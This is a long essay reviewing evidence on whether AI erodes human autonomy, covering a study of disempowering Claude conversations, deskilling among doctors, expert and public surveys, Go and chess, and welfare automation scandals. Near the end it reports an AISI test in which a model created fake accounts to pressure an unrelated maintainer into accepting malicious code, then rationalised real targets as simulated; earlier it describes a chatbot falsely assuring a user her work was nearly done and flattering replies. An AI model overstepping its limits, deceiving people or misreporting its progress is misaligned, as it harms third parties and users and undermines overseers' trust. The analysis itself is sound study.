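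Users asked for all this and rarely pushed back. Anthropic concludes that Claude wasn't overriding anyone's agency, because people gave up their judgement voluntarily. That is a good reason to think Claude didn't interfere with them, but it doesn't show that they were acting autonomously. A person who asks a chatbot whether to shower or eat first has probably not considered deferring to it as carefully as a monk who takes a vow of obedience after years of reflection. About 1 in 300 conversations also involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and signs of disempowerment were more common when users were vulnerable.

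### Regret and approval

In a few conversations, users later reported what they had done. Claude detected signs that people had adopted a distorted belief, and often acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

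These cases are the study's most direct evidence of lost authenticity, because the users judged the messages by their own standards. Still, users can easily disown a message that gets a bad response. Someone who had received a loving reply might have thought that the same words expressed her feelings perfectly.

Regret is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Users who had adopted conspiracy theories mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money. Others may have regretted following Claude's advice without telling it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their counts of actual disempowerment are probably too low.

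The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted a flattering AI more. It also has an innocent explanation, since a person who asks an AI to write a difficult message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased. The pattern appeared in every subject area, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations higher.

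Approval matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested a program that Anthropic built to predict which replies are better, using 360 invented conversations in which a user invited the AI to take over. Choosing the reply the program rated highest, out of as many as 32, didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. This kind of training may not worsen the problem, but it doesn't seem to correct it.

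The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took several months, so the models can't fully explain it. Users also discussed personal matters more often, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the share also rose within those subjects.

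The share of worrying conversations could rise because users report fewer simple mistakes, even if disempowerment is no more common. For example, if users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 40 are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes, the worrying ones make up 4% of the total. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 40 make up nearly 7%. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, and records like these can't distinguish between such causes.

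### Users who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot daily. Participants recorded video diaries about their use of AI, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work in the spring and early summer of 2025.

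Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. They felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. A man the researchers call Liam fixed a door after ChatGPT identified a part from his photo. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with better emails, more respect from male colleagues and higher pay.

People kept using AI even after serious failures. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult and taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

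Many participants still worried about AI. Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". Elsa, a German actor, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. Participants rarely felt that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or technology itself. Gradual disempowerment might feel like this at first, with people managing their own affairs better while losing influence over collective decisions. But most people already felt they had little influence over such things before chatbots existed.

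The researchers deliberately recruited enthusiastic early users, so people who had tried AI, felt worse and given it up were unlikely to be in the study. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI. Google funded the research, employed several of the authors and sells its own chatbot.

### Whether feeling capable is evidence of agency

People can be wrong about how much agency they have. Their feelings are good evidence when they can be checked against results, as Liam's could when his door worked again, but nobody can check Rhonda's percentages. Charmaine's pay rise was real, but she might have earned it anyway as she gained experience.

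In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Wu and colleagues, some people who used AI were more confident than their results justified. This gives some reason to doubt the gains that participants described to Beacock and colleagues, who themselves warn that some of those gains may be illusory.

However, confidence can give people agency, because a person who thinks she can get a job is more likely to apply for it. Sheilagh, a musician at the start of her career, said that AI reminded her of "all the good things that I possess". That helps her if she has those qualities, but a flattering AI would have told her she did even if she didn't.

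The ethnographic study and the analysis of Claude conversations may even describe the same kind of event in opposite ways. Sarah, an American participant in the ethnographic study, felt that AI had helped her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a typical sign of potential disempowerment when a chatbot tells a user that her partner is manipulative and that she must leave. If Sarah's boyfriend was unfaithful and she wanted a faithful one, AI helped her act on true beliefs and her own values, but she could have felt just as strong if the chatbot had talked her into a false suspicion. Neither team could find out the facts about the partners.

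Researchers could at least test whether people still feel in control after learning more about how an AI influences them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study in which people chatted with an AI companion for a month. Interviewers then revealed in stages how it worked, including the conversational strategies its makers had given it. If someone still feels in control after learning this, the feeling can't depend on ignorance of how the chatbot was influencing her.

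### People who had no expert to ask

The best argument that AI enlarges people's agency is that it gives them access to expertise, and this argument doesn't depend on how confident users feel. Koh, a parent in Singapore, needed support services for an autistic son and didn't know what questions to ask. After studying the subject with AI, Koh could "test and see" whether clinicians knew their field. A cheap chatbot gives families something like the doctor relative or paid second opinion that wealthier families have often had.

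This is also a gain in republican terms. Clinicians have considerable power over a parent who can't follow what they say, and a parent who can question them can more easily contest their decisions. AI can therefore reduce one kind of domination even if it creates another. Its advice should be compared with the help that people like Koh would otherwise have had. That may be none, and an adviser that is often wrong can still be much better than guessing.

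The argument is strongest while human experts remain available, because Koh can then check the chatbot and the clinicians against each other. If the chatbot replaced the clinicians, Koh would lose that ability and depend on whoever ran the chatbot. A wrong answer from the chatbot could also turn a parent against a good clinician.

The people with the least support reported the largest gains. Angela, an American with several jobs, had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends. She called her chatbot her "personal trainer", her "nutritionist" and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI mainly for paperwork and looking things up. People with settled lives like his noticed smaller changes.

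This is what one would expect if AI most helps people who lack other help. But Angela also resembles the users Sharma and colleagues would consider vulnerable, and she has fewer people around her who might notice if the chatbot were wrong. Participants who doubted their own judgement tended to defer to AI more. Lila, for instance, kept reworking her emails because she assumed ChatGPT always wrote better than she could. The same person may well both gain options and become easier to mislead. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow people like Angela for years and compare them with similar people who had no chatbot, some of whom might have found new friends.

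### Doctors who work with AI

Hospitals can measure doctors' ability directly rather than rely on self-reports. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. After introducing the AI, the centres used it on some days but not others.

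Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If AI caused the fall, the deskilling matters even under Sharma and colleagues' definition, because it would leave doctors less able to see what is there, including what the AI had missed.

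However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. Zhou also points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. With more patients to see, the doctors may have spent less time on each one.

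The centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest falls, which would also happen if they had just had an unusually good three months. The study included only centres that adopted AI, so it can't show whether rates were falling elsewhere.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in those examinations, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. If the patients had been alike and the tool had helped at all, one would expect a higher rate. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides unaided skill had changed.

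van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Buijsman, offer a different interpretation in a letter to the journal. They suggest that doctors who work with AI may practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other tasks, such as deciding which growths matter. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

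A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of patients before using AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Among the experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small decline is still possible, but one as large as in Poland would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

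Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Doctors might pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once they know they can no longer rely on it. If Ruth's judgement works the same way, she would be more likely to make a bad decision on a day when her adviser happened to be unavailable than if she had stopped using it months before.

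## What experts and the public believe

Many of the predicted effects of AI on freedom have not happened yet, so researchers can't study them through records of real use. Researchers have therefore asked experts what they expect, and members of the public what they fear and want.

### How 272 experts compared the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. Using the Delphi method, they had the experts rate the risks in September 2025, then showed them everyone's anonymous ratings and reasons in October and November and let them change their own ratings. About four in five completed all three rounds.

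One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, which may make people feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

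For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
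|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Loss of agency and autonomy isn't among them. It was also outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. On average, they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% if practical safeguards are in place.

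This is weaker evidence about freedom than it looks, because the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and breaches of privacy, but not loss of autonomy. If millions of people like Ruth let an adviser run their lives and became healthier and richer, the scale would have no obvious place to record their loss of independence. Experts had to describe the risk in terms of harms the scale did cover. One cited financial losses of more than $10,000, and another cited suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support.

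The list of risks also splits the worry into several parts. Overreliance on AI is listed separately, although its definition and that of false information both mention compromised autonomy. An expert who feared that people would come to depend on a chatbot owned by a powerful company could reasonably have chosen overreliance, loss of agency or concentration of power. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The difference might also arise because everyone could name a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise rated severity.

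The results on concentration of power matter most for the republican view of freedom. Among the experts, 23.5% named it as a top concern, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to it. They seem to worry more about who will control AI than about people handing their decisions to it.

### Where the experts disagreed

Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing on a rating of vulnerability or responsibility if at least 90% were within one point of the middle rating and most chose it exactly. The experts met this standard for 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. They disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so the averages in the table don't show how widely their opinions ranged.

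On nearly every risk, the experts gave high responsibility to companies that build general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. They gave users moderate responsibility at most. In the published comments on loss of agency, one expert raised the developers' rating because their design choices determine how much autonomy users keep. Another held users primarily responsible because they decide what to delegate, and thought the remedy was for them to learn to use AI critically. This disagreement is largely about values, so more data wouldn't settle whether Ruth or the company should answer for her dependence.

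One argument for concern comes from an expert who imagined a situation like Ruth's, in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by the same two companies. People would get worse at thinking critically, and the companies would gain influence over them without having to seek it.

None of the five published comments on loss of agency argues that the worry is misplaced. The closest to a counterargument is a comment on false information. Its author doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable, because people already know little about many subjects and already pick up falsehoods from sources such as television news. On this view, AI can make things only so much worse. The same could be true of autonomy, since few people formed their opinions independently before chatbots existed. But even if AI can't leave people much worse informed, it could still give one company more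 power over what they believe than a television channel has, because viewers can change channels.

The choice of experts probably made the estimates more pessimistic. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think the danger is exaggerated may be less likely to choose that work. Some volunteered through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people invited by the researchers or their colleagues took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. This bias may have raised all 24 estimates without changing their order much, but different specialists rated different risks, and some groups may be more pessimistic than others.

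### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues reviewed published evidence instead of averaging people's predictions, and took advice from representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, but kept a section on human autonomy alongside one on jobs. They assess the evidence on autonomy cautiously, partly because there are few long-term studies.

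The writers included people from opposing sides of the debate, among them Douglas and Duvenaud of *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*. Contributors don't necessarily agree with everything in the text, but the text is less likely than the Delphi results to reflect the views of one side. The two projects aren't fully independent, because at least six of the writers are also listed as Delphi study authors.

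### What the public expects and wants

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults. In the survey, 53% expected greater use of AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

Most respondents have no special knowledge of whether AI will make people less creative, which is a question of fact, but they are the best authorities on whether they want more control. On Pettit's view, their wishes also help to determine whether AI companies' power over them is arbitrary. The survey can't show how much control people have, or whether they would use more if they got it.

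Pew also asked people who thought the risks to society were high to explain why in their own words. About a quarter said AI would weaken human skills and connections, which was the most common kind of answer. These answers are useful because the question did not suggest them.

Young adults have similar worries. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* describes a survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28 by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and *Harvard Business Review*. Of the respondents, 79% worried that AI makes people lazier, 65% said it weakens critical thinking and 62% believed it makes users less intelligent. These are opinions about people in general, and someone can think AI makes others lazy without expecting it to affect them the same way. The figures may also be too high if respondents only had to agree or disagree, because some people tend to agree with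 any statement in a survey.

The best source on how many young people ask AI for advice is an online Gallup study from November 2026, carried out with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and Век's *Исследование* (2026) gives the sample size as 15,925. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

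The 68% shows that asking AI for advice is normal at this age, but it doesn't show that young people defer to it. It includes both someone who once asked which phone to buy and someone who asks every night whether to leave a boyfriend. Many hardly use AI at all. Only about 20% in the United States, Canada and the UK used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

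### Whether worried people use AI less

Worry clearly doesn't stop most people. In the survey of Americans aged 18 to 28, 74% had used a chatbot in the past month, up from 58% in 2025. If both figures cover the whole sample, many of the worried must be users:

worried users ≥ 79% − 26% = 53% of everyone surveyed

More than seven in ten chatbot users must be worried about laziness, even if all of the 26% who hadn't used one were worried too. By the same reasoning, more than half of users must think that AI weakens critical thinking.

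Worry might still reduce use. The totals would be the same if 67% of worried people and all unworried people had used a chatbot, or if 94% of worried people and no unworried people had. To find out whether worry reduces use, researchers would have to compare individuals, preferably using records of their chatbot use.

Across countries, favourable attitudes to AI only sometimes go with greater use. In a survey of teenagers by the Digital Wellness Lab (2026), Brazilians were the most optimistic about AI and used it most often, while the French were the most sceptical and used it least. But American teenagers were notably more concerned about AI's effects on society and still used it more than the French did. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes Americans as losing trust in AI while finding more reasons to use it. In Japan, trust and use rose together. These surveys measure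 general attitudes to AI, and a person can distrust AI companies without fearing for their own independence.

A survey's introduction may also influence the answers. Digital Wellness Lab's *Pulse AI Chatbots Survey Questions* (2026) told its participants, aged 13 to 17, that it was about using chatbots for learning, creativity and "receiving advice/support", then asked for their overall thoughts about AI. This introduction is fairly neutral, but it presents AI as helpful before participants answer any questions.

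People have good reasons to use something they think is bad for them. A student who gives up AI may fall behind classmates who don't, even if all of them would prefer that nobody used it. People may also limit what they use it for. Among the young Americans EMARKETER describes, 65% used AI in place of Google and 52% used it for work, but only 23% had used it as a friend. Someone who lets a chatbot write her emails but not choose her partner is acting on her worry, but a survey of whether people use AI wouldn't show that.

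### What people give up to decide for themselves

Experiments can measure how much people value control by making them give up money to keep it. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and estimate how likely each was to get it right. Based on these estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

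Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the comparison uses the participants' own estimates. They may have enjoyed backing themselves, but that is also a way of valuing control.

Suppose people feel the same about AI, and Ruth can earn money by betting on her own judgement or on that of an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If she will sacrifice up to 15% of her expected earnings, she will back herself only if she expects to be right at least this often:

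0.90 × (1 − 0.15) = 76.5%

Someone who will sacrifice at most 8% of her expected earnings to bet on herself, rather than on a partner who is right 90% of the time, would need to be right about 83% of the time. If she were right only 60% of the time, betting on herself would lose her a third of her expected earnings, far more than the average participant would accept. A preference for control this strong might keep people independent of a slightly better adviser, but not of a much better one. However, people might give up far more to choose their own husband or career than to bet on themselves in a quiz, and the partner in the experiment was a person, not an AI.

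People may also be satisfied with very little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect statistical model. Participants were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment they were allowed hardly mattered. A company could therefore win Ruth's trust, and she might feel that she was still in charge, if it let her change small details of its recommendations while it kept control of everything important.

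## Cases where machines already outperform people or decide about them

Surveys and wagers can measure how much people want control, but not what happens to that control once a machine far outperforms them. Chess and Go players have lived with such machines for years. Welfare claimants in Australia and the Netherlands fared far worse, though the systems they dealt with were much cruder.

### Chess and Go

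In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. The strength of the best Go programs can now be measured only in games against each other, because humans would "just lose every match" (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*).

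People haven't given up Go. Beheim, who studied 118,348 recorded games between humans from 1600 to 2024, calls AI a boon to Go because Lee's defeat drew attention to the game and players gained excellent teaching software. But high-level play seems to have held steady rather than grown sharply. Beheim's figures imply at least 3,400 recorded games a year from 2008 to 2015 and about 3,500 a year since.

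Young chess players now reach the top sooner. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the game's highest title, at fifteen and a half in 1958, and his record as the youngest stood until 1991. By 2002 the record was twelve years and seven months. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) attributes this change to the combination of strong chess programs, home computers and the internet.

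The quality of play has improved too. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It uses KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. By this measure, play hardly improved for 66 years and then got much better after AlphaGo.

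Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game on record. This move had been coming later over the years because there were more old games to match, but after AlphaGo it came sooner. The new moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves at the same stage of a game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09.

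Memorising what the programs do may explain some of the players' gain, but they seem to have learned something more general too. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

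A rise after 2016 doesn't prove that AI caused it. Better evidence comes from an earlier study by Shin and others, which Bilalić and colleagues describe. Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades, with no clear jump by 2021 from the neural-network programs that appeared in the late 2010s. Players had already been training with very strong programs since the 1990s, so they may have had less to learn from the new ones.

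In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension" in professional games. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights at once. Professionals have sustained more tension since 2016 than before, and the researchers think AI has expanded what people can handle. However, tension began rising around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Tension also doesn't measure skill, since random moves produce even more of it for most of the game.

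AI may have made players both more original and more alike, if they all abandon the old openings for the same new ones. According to *PGD* (2022), professional Go players' moves have matched AI's much more often since 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts surveyed agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. But AI didn't start this trend in Go. Beheim found that the variety of opening moves reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when AlphaGo arrived, but the disruption faded within a few years. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) links the earlier decline to a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones.

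### Why games may mislead

These results give only limited support for optimism, because games lack most of what might make superior capability dangerous. Nobody has to compete with the machine. Spectators and sponsors want to see people play each other, so a better program doesn't replace professionals, whereas a firm that needs its accounts done may not care whether a person or a machine does them.

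The program also has no power over the players. It can show Lee that a move was poor, but it can't fine him or cut off his income. Several strong programs are free, so he can check one against another, and he quickly finds out whether the moves they suggest win games. Ruth can do little of this checking with advice about her career.

Professional players still face pressure to use AI. Beheim describes it as ubiquitous in serious study, so a professional who refused to use it would probably lose more often to rivals who did. Players are free to ignore the machines, but doing so may end their careers.

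### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It identified people through "income averaging", which compared the income they had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). Suppose Ruth was out of work for half the year, truthfully reported no income for those months and received benefits, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income would be A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden that income while claiming benefits, and the government would bill her for money she had been entitled to, a mistake anyone could see by looking at her payslips.

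Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, mentions more than 500,000 victims, but the statement came from political opponents of the ministers who had run the scheme.

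People could dispute a debt, but the government did little to help them win or to learn from the cases it lost. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended giving people a clear path to review of automated decisions and letting independent experts inspect the rules behind them. It also recommended that officials normally stop collecting a debt while someone was disputing it, that the tribunal hearing such cases publish its important first rulings, and that the agency bring those rulings to senior officials' attention. Otherwise the government could keep making the same mistake with other people after losing a case.

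The inquiry's head, Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She described an "extraordinary saga" of "venality, incompetence and cowardice", as Lewis and Jones report in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. The public had criticised the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, and the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether it was legal. The scheme continued for almost three more years, until a Federal Court case established that it was unlawful. The government then agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and cancelled the debts it had based on averaging. The scheme was linked to a number of suicides, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

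### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. The office stopped their payments and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It gave them no reasons, and it treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion, as NL Times (2020) reported.

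The tax office demanded €1,500 a month from one family, more than the mother, Gerda, earned. When she and her partner fell behind, the fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though the other DutchNews article puts the number at just over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts.

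The number of genuine victims is also in dispute. An investigation by the newspaper *NRC* found that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't entitled to (NL Times, June 2026). The government had chosen to believe parents who said they never got a letter, because it assumed its own records were incomplete. The ministry didn't explicitly deny the finding, but said nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file.

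A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called what happened an "unprecedented injustice". A second, broader inquiry examined how the state fights fraud. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), blames all three branches of government. Parliament passed poor laws that did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes and that limited people's access to justice. Officials disregarded legal safeguards when they used data to look for fraud, and their methods made some groups more likely to be suspected. The administrative courts knew how devastating the policies were but failed to protect people. Budget cuts added to the problem, partly because agencies counted on the money they would recover. The committee warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

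### Power without clever machines

Neither government needed an intelligent machine to do this. The Australian error came from simple division. In the Netherlands, software helped officials choose whom to suspect, but the law turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, and people enforced it.

Both schemes meet Pettit's test of domination. The authorities could take away people's income, they did so for years with impunity, and income affects almost every other choice a person makes. On the republican view, even claimants who never received a bill were less free, because the same officials could have sent them one. If only actual interference reduces freedom, the schemes still made the hundreds of thousands of people who were billed less free.

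A more capable system might have prevented some of the mistakes by asking for payslips or noticing that someone had worked for only half the year. But Australian ministers and officials had already failed to act on many warnings from people who understood the problem, so a better system would have helped only if they had wanted to know about the mistakes.

Automation still mattered because it made it easy to issue wrongful accusations in large numbers. Officials examining each case by hand would have sent far fewer bills and might have noticed that many were wrong. Both countries had courts, elections and a free press throughout, so a formal right to challenge a decision doesn't guarantee that a person can get it changed.

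### An AI that acted against a stranger

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project (AISI, 2026). It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection with the test, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

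The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, as was then standard in its cyber tests. In a number of runs, it had also misconfigured the task, so the model wrongly concluded that the task was impossible without going beyond its limits. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

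Such behaviour seems to be very rare elsewhere. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that a search of roughly 481 million records, mainly from training and testing, found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, and no others as serious. But the first stage of the search found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the records, so comparing the four cases with all 481 million understates the risk from connected systems. The search also relied on Claude to review those 9.2 million records, and it didn't cover the AISI test.

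Even a failed attempt can matter for security, which requires *justified* assurance that others won't interfere at will. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was alert, but someone busier or more trusting might have approved the code. Ruth could face the same problem if somebody else's AI deceived her because that was the quickest way to finish its task.

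Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so this wasn't a case of an institution using AI to get its way. AISI's decisions about the test made the attempt possible, but the model's capability was also part of the danger, because a less capable system couldn't have sustained the attempt.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later repeated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An AI's statements about right and wrong are therefore weak protection, much like the moral convictions that Pettit refuses to count as a check on a person's power.

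### O'Sullivan's objection

If governments can do so much harm with simple software, superintelligence may be the wrong thing to worry about. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence hides the power of the companies trying to build it. He points out that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn of catastrophe while racing to create the thing they warn about. The warning makes them seem like the only people responsible enough to be in charge, which helps them raise money and resist democratic control. If everyone believes superintelligence is inevitable, nobody asks whether a company should be allowed to build it.

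He argues that governments neglect people whom AI already harms, such as Amazon's warehouse workers, who need better labour laws rather than a theory of superintelligence. Handheld devices calculate these workers' routes and monitor their breaks, and the system automatically fires those who fall behind.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 supports what he says about power. The board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them and Altman. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but Altman soon returned, and most of the board members who had voted to remove him left. Like the Dutch courts, the board was a formal check that failed when needed. Hamilton's complaint about the unaccountable owners of online platforms would also apply here.

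O'Sullivan has less evidence that fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms. He cites an American executive order that set its strictest requirements for the largest models, and a British taskforce on extreme risks. But he admits that the EU's AI Act does address present harms, and he can't show that warehouse workers would have got better laws without the concern about superintelligence.

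One reply is that both dangers can be real. A warning may be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and some of the people giving this one don't. Sparrow, for example, thinks his argument is a reason to reconsider researching AI at all, a conclusion the companies are unlikely to welcome. The AISI incident, which happened after O'Sullivan's essay appeared, makes the idea of an AI acting against people on its own initiative harder to dismiss as a distraction.

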